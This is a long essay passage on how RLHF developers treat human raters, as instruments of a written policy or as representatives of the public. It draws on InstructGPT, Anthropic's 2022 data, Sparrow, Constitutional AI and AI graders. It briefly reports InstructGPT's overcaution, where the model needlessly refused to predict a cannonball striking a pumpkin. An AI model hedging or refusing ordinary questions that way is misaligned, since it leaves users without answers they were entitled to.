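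Treating disagreement as a fault also carries a risk, because a developer can always get more agreement by writing a cruder rule. If the guidelines told raters to prefer the shorter answer every time, agreement would be nearly perfect but the assistant would be useless. Raters may also disagree because they see a real moral difficulty, and a new rule that settles the labels doesn't resolve it. A defender of the instrument view can reply that raters' objections should reach the policy's writers as comments to be weighed, rather than as stray labels that a majority vote removes. That is a good reply if the writers read the comments, but under this view they have no obligation to change their minds.

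### Similar cases, similar answers

People who ask an assistant much the same question should get answers that follow the same standard. Raters who apply their own standards make this less likely. Suppose 60% of a pool prefers reasoned opinions, 40% prefers neutral summaries, and a different randomly chosen rater judges each of ten nearly identical political questions. The chance that all ten labels agree is 0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The reward model will smooth out much of this variation when the questions are this similar. It will do so less well when they differ more, and the assistant may learn to give opinions on taxes but avoid them on immigration because of who happened to judge each topic.

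A single written rule can cover two topics. OpenAI's 2026 account of the Model Spec includes among the reasons for detailed policies that an assistant rarely knows the user's full situation and that specific guidance makes its behaviour vary less across similar prompts.

Some evidence also suggests that the preferences a written rule overrides are less settled than they look. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, or make one up from cues in the question. They argue that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in alignment. They also found systematic inconsistency in two RLHF datasets, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

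This finding weakens the claim that a developer should defer to unguided labels, since a choice made up on the spot carries little authority. It is less clear that the finding supports a written policy, because Ghafouri and colleagues argue for checking whether responses are real preferences before combining them, not for replacing preferences with rules. A defender of the representative view could accept the finding and give raters more time, or ask them each question twice.

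A more serious worry is that raters who follow a policy consistently will also repeat its mistakes consistently. One rater with a strange idea about medical advice affects a few labels, but if the policy's author has the same idea, every rater is supposed to follow it. The best reply is that an error in one document is easier to find and correct than the same error scattered over thousands of labels. But the error in the policy does more damage until someone finds it, so this argument depends on outsiders being able to read the policy.

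### Someone to hold responsible

Coyne argues that the extension model tends to keep responsibility with the developer. If raters are experts or representatives, the developer can say it had reason not to interfere with their judgments, and some of the responsibility passes to them. Raters are poorly placed to take responsibility because they are usually anonymous, each saw only a small part of the data, and none of them decided to release the product. Coyne mentions the danger of a "responsibility gap", in which an AI system causes harm and nobody answers for it.

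A developer can also create this gap on purpose. Coyne adapts the idea of "agency laundering" to describe a company that advertises its raters as independent while still choosing, instructing and overruling them. Some of the blame for bad answers then appears to pass to raters who had little control. A company that openly tells its raters to apply its written policy can't shift blame in this way.

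Who holds power in labelling work also supports treating raters as instruments. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images. They found that the interests and priorities of people above the raters shaped the labels, and that these people imposed the categories while often presenting the work as technical. Preference comparison is a different task from image labelling, but its hierarchy is similar. If clients and managers already control what raters may choose, calling the raters representatives hides who is responsible.

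A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how people can try to hold a policy's author responsible. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, reports that the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide cited several versions of the company's behaviour guidelines in its complaint. In July 2022, the guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. By May 2024, they required it not to change or quit the conversation, though they also forbade it to encourage or enable self-harm. The family's lawyer called this contradictory. These are allegations, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But the family could base its case on what the company wrote and when it changed the text, without tracing any of the raters.

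A developer may still try to avoid responsibility by blaming the way others applied its policy. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that any political biases that emerged despite its guidelines were "bugs, not features". This commits the company to fixing them, but it also blames the execution rather than the rule. Meta went further and described the passages on children as inconsistent with its policies, although its own staff had approved the document that contained them. The written record made that defence hard to believe. The case is evidence that a written policy helps to assign responsibility, provided it includes the names or roles of the people who approved it.

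### The company's product and its voice

Coyne's argument from property rights is that developers have their own stake in what their assistants say. A company's reputation depends on how its assistant talks to users, and the company may also have an interest in the assistant's output as its own speech. He thinks this supports the extension model fairly strongly on style and helpfulness, and slightly elsewhere. If a company wants a formal assistant and most raters prefer a chatty one, the company does nobody an injustice by choosing the formal one, though it may lose customers.

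Ownership has limits, however. A car's owner may choose its colour but not its speed past a school, because the speed affects other people. Similarly, a company may choose its assistant's tone, but whether the assistant tells a voter who won an election, or how it talks to a child, affects people beyond the company and its customers.

The free speech claim is also legally uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that a judge in an earlier case against Character.AI, a chatbot company, rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected chatbot output and let most of the family's claims proceed. One such ruling doesn't settle the law, and a company could have a moral claim to set its product's voice without a constitutional one. The argument from ownership therefore supports the instrument view well on tone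 and format, but only weakly on the questions people argue about most.

### Power in a few hands

The instrument view makes the people who write the policy very powerful. A few people can decide how an assistant speaks to millions, and Coyne warns that this risks elitism and paternalism. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that making all such decisions alone would break its charter commitment to avoid "undue concentration of power". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a report on a survey about the Model Spec, opens by stating that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

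Kirk and colleagues give the best reply. They agree that developers who write detailed definitions impose restrictions from the top down, but add that an unguided process often leaves the decision to another small and unrepresentative group, such as a few US crowdworkers or the internet users who enjoy comparing chatbots. They think this may be even more dangerous because the power is disguised. Their argument applies to careless use of raters' opinions, but not to a pool that does represent the public.

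Minorities have particular reason to worry about who chooses the belief. Röttger and colleagues warn that the choice may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. The consequences can be serious. Meta's document allowed the assistant to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". A Black rater who marked such an answer unacceptable would have been wrong under the guidelines, and a developer that enforced them strictly would have corrected her.

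A written policy can also protect minorities better than a vote can. If 95% of raters see nothing wrong with a joke about a small religious group, a majority vote will favour the joke. A rule against demeaning religious groups protects that group even if no rater belongs to it. The people who write the policy may leave out such a rule, but that is an objection to the choice of writers more than to the use of raters as instruments.

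### Variety without proportion

If raters have no authority of their own, the makeup of the pool doesn't affect the legitimacy of a developer's decisions, so it doesn't need to match the population for that purpose. Coyne calls concerns about diversity and representation "misplaced" on the extension model. He would expect the pool to lean towards people demographically similar to the designers, since they may be better at predicting what the designers would choose. Bhandari reaches a related conclusion that a project can employ people who have never experienced hate speech if a precise codebook defines it, but that raters with that experience become more valuable if the definition is loose.

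There is still one good reason to hire varied raters: they may notice harms that the policy's writers missed. Röttger and colleagues recommend diverse raters even under the prescriptive paradigm, because guidelines always have gaps and raters' unconscious biases persist. In Coyne's evidence model, people in a particular position may be the only ones who can foresee how a decision will hurt them. A rater with a disability might recognise that a cheerful answer is condescending when the policy's writers thought it was kind. She gives them a reason to revise the policy, but they still decide whether to change it.

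A developer looking for overlooked harms needs a varied pool of raters, even if its proportions don't match the population's. A random pool of 40 people has about a 67% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 1% of the population (0.99⁴⁰). The developer should therefore recruit a few people from that group deliberately, even though this makes the pool less representative. It should also let raters write comments, because they can't explain what is wrong with both answers just by choosing one.

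### What the view requires of the pipeline

A developer should select raters by how well they apply the policy to new cases, and retest them whenever its text changes. Long guidelines take training to learn and time to consult, and Röttger and colleagues link this to a shift towards experienced annotators. A rater paid by the item, with thirty seconds for each pair, will fall back on her own taste, however well she did on the entrance test.

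The instructions should name the section of the policy that applies, so that raters don't have to guess whose standard to use. Raters also need a way to report that the policy doesn't decide the case. If they have to pick an answer anyway, the developer will mistake their guesses for applications of the rule.

Developers should also check their reference labels against the policy. A staff member may label by what the team meant rather than what it wrote, so a rater who disagrees with her could be reading the policy correctly. The developer should be able to justify every reference label from the text, or else amend the text.

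Combining raters' labels reduces careless errors but doesn't correct shared misreadings. If each rater applies a rule correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. If an ambiguous phrase misleads 60% of raters, a majority of three is right only about 35% of the time, and a majority of five about 32%. Close votes should go to someone who knows the policy well. Coyne adds that a percentage can mislead on the extension model, where a single verdict is usually enough. A 60–40 split among raters applying one rule signals confusion or error, and training on it as a mild preference would build the confusion into the model.

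### The question moves to the author

A developer could meet all these requirements and still have a policy that nobody has reason to accept. Accurate raters give the assistant's behaviour whatever authority the policy has, but no more. If the policy on political questions is unjustified, raters who follow it 99% of the time only make the assistant follow an unjustified policy more closely.

The normative question therefore remains, but it is now about who writes the policy. *Living constitutions* (2026) asks who writes the first version of such a document and where its legitimacy comes from. At OpenAI, according to the company's 2026 account, any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text. That account explains who decides, but not why people outside the company should accept the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*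 (2026) raises the same problem with AI companies and online platforms, which often set rules for the public without any authority that the public recognises. On the instrument view, a developer has to answer that complaint by defending the policy and its own right to write it, not by hiring different raters.

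## Which view published training pipelines follow

Developers seldom say whether their raters represent anyone, so better evidence comes from whom they hired, what they told raters to do, and how they handled labels they disagreed with. Three teams described this in some detail in 2022, and none treated its raters as representatives of the public. OpenAI's work on InstructGPT and DeepMind's on the chatbot Sparrow come close to treating raters as instruments of a written policy. Anthropic let its raters decide what the key terms meant but didn't claim that they represented anyone else.

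### InstructGPT and the researchers' standard

In a section called "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues first name the raters, whose choices trained the model, and then themselves, because they wrote the guidelines and settled the edge cases. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, since they wrote about 80% of the prompts for which raters compared answers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's own networks. The researchers say they don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

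That answer leaves the raters' role open, but the hiring test gives more evidence about it. Two parts of the test, flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, had a 75% cutoff for agreement with the researchers. In another part, candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies out of 7, with a cutoff of 6. These cutoffs were soft. The researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results, so a candidate at 74% could in principle still be hired. But each of these parts measured how closely a candidate's judgment matched the researchers' own.

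The remaining part asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. OpenAI couldn't legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to find a team that could spot sensitive content in many areas. A developer would ask this if it wanted raters to notice things its staff might miss. The question doesn't make the pool representative, because a person can be good at spotting insults to a group without belonging to it. Of the 19 raters who answered OpenAI's survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American, and three-quarters were under 35. The researchers say the team clearly didn't represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them.

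InstructGPT learned to hedge too much, and the researchers suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. If they are right, the raters followed their instructions, and the model learned a fault that was in the guidelines.

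OpenAI also checked whether its results depended on the particular people it had screened. It hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The two groups may have judged different material, so this doesn't show that screening lowers agreement, but there is no sign that it raised it. In another check, the researchers split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters in the groups used for training.

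These checks suggest that swapping one contractor for another made little difference. They can't show that the contractors' preferences match the public's, because both groups of contractors were hired through the same vendors for the same job.

Coyne counts InstructGPT as a case of his extension model. His best evidence is Ouyang and colleagues' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". His classification seems right, except that the guidelines left hard cases to the raters' own judgment, so part of the standard was never written down. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. The representative view could support such a rule, but they did not adopt it.

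### Anthropic's raters and their own definitions

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took nearly the opposite approach. They wanted to test training techniques, not to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let raters interpret these words themselves. Raters chatted with a model that gave two answers at each turn. Some asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest answer, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer. The first large batch of data had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harm comparisons.

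Anthropic invited US workers on the crowdwork site MTurk, found the most prolific, and looked at how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. It did not select raters by whether they agreed with its staff. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

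When Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the raters', the two agreed only about 63% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50% with two answers to choose from, so kappa was roughly 0.26. On the instrument view, the raters had failed. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor but had not filtered their raters by it. They also found that their largest reward model, which had learned from the raters, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, probably because it averaged out individual mistakes. However, the sample had only about 320 comparisons, and the researchers suspected it was a poor one.

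Coyne places this project under his evidence model, in which raters know something the designers don't. That fits the way Anthropic chose them. The raters' freedom did not amount to authority. At the stage when Anthropic picked its preferred workers, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, or 4% each on average. On the representative view, this gives people more say in the result simply because they completed more work. The pool was also American. When a user asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the model cited US law and American opinion polls. Bai and colleagues thought this was probably a result of using US raters.

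They also didn't claim any authority for the pool of raters. They wrote that they had avoided the question of how deployed AI models should behave, and that it shouldn't be left to researchers alone. They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a preference dataset, with a governance structure that gave more of society a say. This proposal is much closer to the representative view than their own data collection was.

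Anthropic also limited the raters' freedom by telling them that "lying isn't helpful" and banning a few whose work was very poor. It didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Ratings may be good evidence of which answers people like, but they are poor evidence of accuracy when raters don't have time to look things up.

### Sparrow and its 23 rules

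DeepMind gave its raters much narrower questions. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) broke the goals of helpful, correct and harmless dialogue into 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater saw one rule, tried to make the dialogue agent Sparrow break it in conversation, and then reported whether it had. DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies. During training, Sparrow's reward combined a score for how much raters would like a reply with an average score for how well it followed the rules.

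The researchers wrote the harm rules after consulting published work on harmful language. An in-house lawyer helped with the rules on medical, legal and financial advice, and the rule on conspiracy theories drew on a Wikipedia page. That rule forbids Sparrow to endorse "views commonly considered to be conspiracy theories", so a rater applying it has to consider what most people believe. But the researchers set the standard, not the rater, because they chose common opinion as the test.

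DeepMind recruited native English speakers in the UK who had at least an undergraduate degree, and 81% of them were white. Before starting, they practised on five to ten tasks the researchers had written, and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each one. For the rule and preference judgments, the researchers also set questions with a clear right answer, and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right. This is a sensible way to find people who can apply rules, though a representative sample of the public would look very different.

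The researchers then tested whether specific rules made judgments more consistent. Two raters independently judged each of 1,078 conversations against specific harm rules and against a general rule not to say anything harmful. On a chance-corrected measure like kappa, agreement was 0.53 on whether Sparrow had broken any specific rule, compared with 0.37 for the general rule. But some specific rules worked badly, and agreement was low on subtle matters such as microaggressions. Agreement was also fairly low (0.44) when raters chose the best of three replies, despite their training.

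Coyne also puts Sparrow under the evidence model, because whether a reply contains financial advice looks objective. The instrument view seems to fit better, because the researchers wrote the rules, used their own answers to train raters, and could change how much each rule counted after the raters had finished. Glaese and colleagues call this ability to reweight rules a key practical advantage of detailed rules, which would make little sense if the raters' judgments were supposed to bind the developer.

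Raters who work as instruments can still show a policy's author where it has gaps. When the researchers asked the raters to provoke anything harmful, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered. This is only about 3%, but a developer that asked raters solely about its existing rules could have missed them.

Glaese and colleagues say that their method isn't enough to make a system legitimate, and that future systems will also need input from users and affected groups. They add that a developer could use the same method to enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, and nothing in the raters' work would prevent this.

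Coyne's survey places two papers under the authority model: one on jury learning, and one by Ramesh and colleagues (2024) on a training method that gives priority to the groups a model serves worst. Neither describes how a company trained its assistant. So far, the representative view has had more influence on proposals for reform than on the pipelines that developers have described.

### When an AI grader replaces the rater

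Glaese and colleagues point out that a person can keep only a handful of rules in mind at once. In their comparison of specific and general rules, no rater judged a conversation against more than five. A language model can reread a long policy for every pair of answers, which is one attraction of AI graders. According to Coyne, early studies found that training on AI feedback worked about as well as training on human feedback, or better, and cost much less.

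The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in a 2022 paper, *Constitutional AI*. People write a list of principles, and a language model judges answers by them. Anthropic's researchers started with models that had learned helpfulness from human raters, then used AI feedback to make them harmless. People therefore no longer compared answers for harm, which is where disagreement about what an assistant may say matters most.

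On the instrument view, replacing human raters with an AI grader does not reduce legitimacy, because the raters had no authority of their own. If an exam board replaced its markers with accurate software, pupils would have the same reasons as before to accept or reject the marking scheme. The developer only has to show that the AI grader applies the policy at least as well as people did.

A model grader that counts the vaccine dispute as "controversial" may repeat this mistake in 100,000 comparisons, and taking the majority of three answers won't help much if it makes the same error each time. A developer that replaces human raters with a model also loses people who might object. A rater who has to reward an answer she finds appalling can complain to the policy's author, refuse the work or talk to a journalist. Under the instrument view, her objection isn't a vote, but someone still has to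 notice when a policy is bad.

Replacing raters with an AI grader loses much more on the representative view. On the contested political question, a random sample of raters would record that about 60% of people prefer a reasoned opinion. An AI grader whose policy requires the neutral summary should pick the summary every time, so the training data would record neither the public's preference nor the fact that people disagreed. The developer could instead tell the grader to predict what the public would choose, but that would produce an estimate of public opinion, not a decision by members of the public.

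Arguably, the public is still involved, because a language model has learned from the writing of millions of people. Coyne sees some merit in this idea. He says that when a model applies a principle, it draws on its original training text for the meaning of words and for intuitions about how they apply. He therefore describes Constitutional AI as a mixture in which the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, while the model adds evidence or, in some sense, authority.

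The claim to authority is hard to reconcile with the conditions he sets for human raters. Nobody chose the writers of that text at random or made sure they resembled the population. Someone who posted ten thousand comments may count for far more than someone who posted none, and the developer never agreed to follow their views. The text may contain good evidence of what people believe, but that doesn't give its writers the authority to set policy.

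Scores given by a machine can still represent the public's preferences. InstructGPT's reward model scored answers that no rater had seen, but it had learned how to score them from raters' choices. If those raters had been a proper sample of the public, someone who holds the representative view could accept the arrangement, though they would still want to know how well the model predicted the raters' choices. An AI grader that follows a company's written policy has no such link to the public.

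Two variations on Constitutional AI try to restore the link between the written policy and a population. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chooses the principles. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model extracts principles from choices people have already made. This could turn raters' preferences into a readable policy, but whether that policy represented anyone would depend on who the raters were and whether the principles described their choices accurately.

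### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He writes that when companies buy human data, they agree with a data vendor on detailed instructions, including priorities and difficult cases. In one example, a contract worth about $500,000 runs for six weeks, with a new batch of labels each week. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard more of the early data for quality problems.

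The company buying the labels sets the task, reviews the results, and narrows its requirements until the labels improve its model. This fits the view of raters as skilled instruments. Rejecting poor work is compatible with either view, since an election official can also reject a spoiled ballot. But if raters represent a population, the company needs a test of quality that doesn't depend on whether it likes their choices. Judging a batch by whether the resulting model does better on the company's own tests doesn't meet that requirement, because those tests already reflect the company's view of what counts as better.

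Other recent cases also fit the instrument view. Meta expected contractors to follow the confidential document that Reuters obtained. NVIDIA's 2025 rater pool was international, but the company's hiring requirements and its filter on disagreement make more sense if raters are instruments than if they are representatives. The 2026 system in which AI graders look for ambiguities in a policy fits the instrument view even more closely, because it treats disagreement as a reason to rewrite the policy.

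These cases show that some large companies use the instrument view, but they don't show how common it is, because they are not a random sample of the industry. Companies choose what to publish, and journalists are more likely to report on a document that contains something shocking.

Some training now needs no opinion from a rater. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can generate one answer with this requirement in the prompt and another without it, and mark the first as better. In mathematics, the developer can mark the correct answer as better. Lambert says the other main uses of human labour are now writing prompts and working on tasks at the limit of what models can do. If so, people may have less influence over which answers are preferred and more over which tasks models are trained on.

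Companies can also collect preferences from their users, who aren't paid raters and haven't read any guidelines. ChatGPT has sometimes shown a user two answers and asked which is better, and many products have buttons for approval and disapproval. Some companies train on these clicks, while others only use them to measure performance. Users seem to have a better claim to be heard than contractors, since they have to live with the result, but the people who click are a self-selected group, and heavy users have more chances to do so. A user who prefers an answer for her own purposes also may not have considered what the assistant should say to everyone else.

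### Three ways to confuse the raters' role

Coyne identifies three failures that occur when developers mix up what their raters are for. He calls them self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution.

A pipeline is self-defeating when one part undermines another. Coyne finds a minor case in InstructGPT, where OpenAI screened raters for agreement with its researchers but also asked them which groups' sensitive speech they could identify. These aims conflict if the test includes a slur that the researchers didn't recognise, because the reference label would be wrong and a candidate who labelled the slur correctly would lose marks. In other cases the aims can be compatible, since a company may want raters who share its general standards but know more slang than its staff.

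His example from Anthropic is less convincing. He says the company kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which would have mixed the researchers' judgments with the raters' own. But in their account of how they recruited raters, Bai and colleagues say they used the channel and email to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems, and that they raised pay after raters reported that some models were slow. If they used the channel only for these purposes, it did little to compromise the raters' independence.

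In the same project, raters could say how strongly they preferred an answer, but Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. That is reasonable when testing a training method, but it would defeat the purpose of a survey, because a rater who can barely choose between two answers is telling the developer something about public opinion.

Fragmentation occurs when the instructions are so vague that raters answer different questions. Suppose three raters have to choose the "less harmful" answer to a political question. The first thinks about company policy and picks the neutral summary. The second follows her own taste and picks the reasoned opinion, while the third picks the opinion because she thinks most people would. The opinion wins two to one, but that isn't a majority on any single question.

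Coyne sees this problem in OpenAI's instruction to InstructGPT's raters to make sure that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. His criticism is slightly unfair to OpenAI, since the guidelines also explained each word with examples. Anthropic's data is more exposed to the problem because Anthropic left the definitions of help and harm to its raters. Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters so often disagree. Raters agreed more on Sparrow's specific rules, which is consistent with his suggestion, though specific rules may also just be easier to judge.

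Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of its raters doesn't match what it did with them. The three teams from 2022 mostly avoid this because they are frank in their papers. Misattribution is more likely in a short public statement. A company might say that its assistant "learned from human preferences" when its raters had spent months applying a 200-page policy. The statement would be true in a sense, since people did choose between the answers, but most readers would think the raters had chosen the answers they liked.

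Coyne compares the worst form of this to what Rubel, Castro and Pham called agency laundering in 2019. A person who launders agency hides who was responsible for a decision, typically by putting a technology or a process between themselves and the result. Here, the developer hides its responsibility behind raters whom it still controls.

One way to test a developer's claim that its raters are independent is to ask for labels that it disliked but used anyway. A company that claims to represent the public but can't produce any such labels deserves suspicion. Anthropic could provide some, because its researchers disagreed with raters on more than a third of the comparisons they checked and had not removed raters for disagreeing. OpenAI would have fewer to provide, but it didn't need to pass the test because it had openly said that InstructGPT followed its researchers' preferences.

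AI graders make it easier for a company to hide its own role in deciding which answers are better, because there is no human rater who could contradict its account. The company can say that a neutral system judged the answers and leave out that its own staff wrote the policy and chose the model that applied it.

### What developers have not disclosed

To tell which view a current assistant's developer followed, a reader would need the guidelines given to raters or AI graders, the developer's reasons for dismissing raters, and a record of what it did with labels that conflicted with its policy. Developers don't routinely publish these, partly because of contracts. Lambert says that data companies' standard terms often forbid the buyer to release what it makes from the data, so a developer that wants to publish may first have to renegotiate.

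Outsiders would also need the share of human labels broken down by subject to tell which view a pipeline follows. Suppose two companies each take 90% of their preference data from AI graders and 10% from people. The first uses people for political and moral questions and AI graders for computer code, while the second does the reverse. Someone who holds the representative view could defend part of the first company's pipeline if it chose those people well, but almost none of the second's.

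## How far a written policy settles the rater's answer

Raters can be instruments of a policy only if the policy usually determines which answer they should pick. Where it doesn't, they have to choose for themselves, even if the developer records the result as an application of its policy. Lawyers call this room to choose discretion. Several research groups have tried to measure how much discretion raters have.

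### Short definitions and detailed guidelines

In the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues, kappa was 0.20 among people who gave their personal feelings and 0.78 among those with detailed guidelines. A third group of 20 people, also randomly assigned, answered the same question as the group with guidelines ("Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?") but had only a short definition of hate speech. Kappa in this group was 0.15.

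People asked to apply the short definition agreed no more than those who gave their feelings, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. The detailed guidelines cut raw disagreement on the same question from 27.5% to 6.3%.

This result supports the instrument view, provided the developer writes more than a few words about helpfulness and harm. But the experiment covered only one topic with two possible labels. Preference raters have a harder task because they may agree that neither of two answers is hateful and still have to decide which is better.

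High agreement doesn't make the labels correct either. Suppose one company counts attacks on a religion's doctrines as hate speech, while another counts only attacks on its followers. Raters at each company could reach a kappa of 0.78, yet the two companies would label a post mocking a doctrine differently. Each kappa would show that raters understood their company's policy, but not which company had the better definition.

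Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are neutral, because detailed guidelines are meant to get every rater to apply the same belief. Raters can also agree because they share a bias. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which targeted instructions reduced but didn't eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels.

### What judges do when the rules run out

Legal philosophers have long disputed what judges do when a rule doesn't settle a case. H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and an uncertain edge, and that at the edge a judge has to choose because the law doesn't determine the answer.

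Ronald Dworkin replied that judges are still bound by principles when no rule settles a case. A rule either applies or doesn't, but a judge must weigh principles against each other. She might have to balance the quiet of the park against a disabled visitor's need for a motorised scooter. On Dworkin's account, she must look for the answer that the law as a whole best supports, even if she would prefer another.

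*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) applies the debate between Hart and Dworkin to raters. Suppose a policy requires the assistant to avoid opinions on controversial topics and also to answer the user's question, and a user asks whether the town should close its library. On Hart's account, a rater who picks the answer with an opinion is adding a small piece of policy that its author didn't write. On Dworkin's account, she may still be applying the policy, as long as she weighs its principles honestly.

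The instrument view needs something like Dworkin's account of hard cases, because otherwise raters make policy in every such case. But even if Dworkin is right about judges, a developer can't tell from a label whether a rater weighed the principles or followed her own taste. Two honest raters may also weigh the same principles differently.

Courts control discretion in ways that most labelling projects don't. Judges usually publish reasons, higher courts can overrule them, and precedents develop one case at a time. A rater's choice matters much less than a judge's, but Buyl and colleagues point out that a deployed model can repeat it across millions of conversations before anyone reviews it.

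### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl and colleagues measure discretion by taking a prompt with two answers and checking, for each principle separately, which answer fits it better. A principle may favour one answer, favour the other or favour neither. They then put the pair into one of three categories:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
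- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Suppose a user asks for the assistant's opinion on inheritance tax, and the policy has three principles: be helpful, balance both sides of political controversies, and don't be aggressive.

| Answers compared | Be helpful | Balance both sides | Don't be aggressive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
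| Neutral summary or rude refusal | Summary | Neither | Summary | Consensus |
| Neutral summary or reasoned opinion | Opinion | Summary | Neither | Conflict |
| Neutral summary or the same summary with two sentences swapped | Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifference |

The policy settles only the comparison with the rude refusal. To choose between the summary and the opinion, the rater has to decide whether balance matters more than helpfulness here. When the two summaries differ only in sentence order, no principle can explain her choice.

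Buyl and colleagues applied 21 short principles from Collective Constitutional AI to two open datasets. The principles included being helpful, avoiding racism and sexism, and protecting free speech. One dataset was the harm portion of Anthropic's 2022 data, whose raters mostly defined harm for themselves. The other was PKU-SafeRLHF, from a group at Peking University. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs of responses, and each principle gave no reason to prefer either response in more than half of the pairs.

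When the principles agreed on which response was better, human labels contradicted that consensus in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU's general labels. The PKU raters' separate labels for helpfulness and safety contradicted it in 20.0% and 14.0% of cases, respectively. Buyl and colleagues call this disagreement with the consensus "arbitrariness". Random guessing would contradict the consensus 50% of the time, so the figure for Anthropic's data would result if raters followed the consensus in 42% of these pairs and guessed in the other 58%.

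That comparison gives a sense of scale, but it would be unfair to accuse the raters of guessing or disobedience, because nobody had shown them the 21 principles. The figure measures how far their choices departed from a list that researchers applied afterwards, and the raters may have had good reasons that are not on the list.

Buyl and colleagues also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to determine which answer each principle favoured. Judging whether an answer endorses cruelty can itself require discretion, as they acknowledge, so the consensus was GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles. When they asked GPT-4o which answer was better overall, it went against that consensus less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 9.3% of the time on Anthropic's data, and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%.

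A consensus can also rest on a slight preference under a single principle. If GPT-4o rates one answer as slightly more respectful of non-Western views and rates the two answers equal on the other 20 principles, that counts as a consensus, and a rater who picks the other, warmer answer has made an "arbitrary" choice. Buyl and colleagues record only which answer a principle favours, not how strongly, so the 28.9% may include many cases in which the principles favoured one answer only slightly.

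The results on conflict hold whether or not the raters saw the principles, and are more troubling for the instrument view. A developer that gave raters this list and no ranking would leave them to decide roughly one pair in six, plus all the pairs the list doesn't cover. More detailed guidelines might leave fewer pairs to the raters, but many published lists of principles are about this short.

### The ranking that nobody wrote

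When principles conflict, raters' choices together form a ranking of them. In one example from Anthropic's data, a user with no work experience asks for help inventing some to get a job as a lawyer. One answer offers to help fix the résumé, which fits the principle of being helpful. The other asks whether the user actually did what he claimed, which fits the principle of putting the common good first. The rater picked the second answer, and so put the common good above helpfulness in this case.

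Buyl and colleagues count how often raters favor each principle when it conflicts with another, then calculate priorities much as chess federations calculate players' ratings. Raters of Anthropic's data gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech came near the bottom, which is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm. No principle prevailed in every conflict. The labels contained a ranking whether or not anyone intended one, so Anthropic would have had to tell the raters if it had wanted free speech to rank higher.

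Buyl and colleagues also tested whether trained models learn the raters' ranking of principles. They measured the difference between two rankings as the share of principle pairs that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed rankings score 100%, and unrelated ones score about 50%. Two reward models they trained on Anthropic's data differed from the raters' ranking by 14% and 21%. The language models they then trained with these reward models differed by 71% and 44%, about as much as before training.

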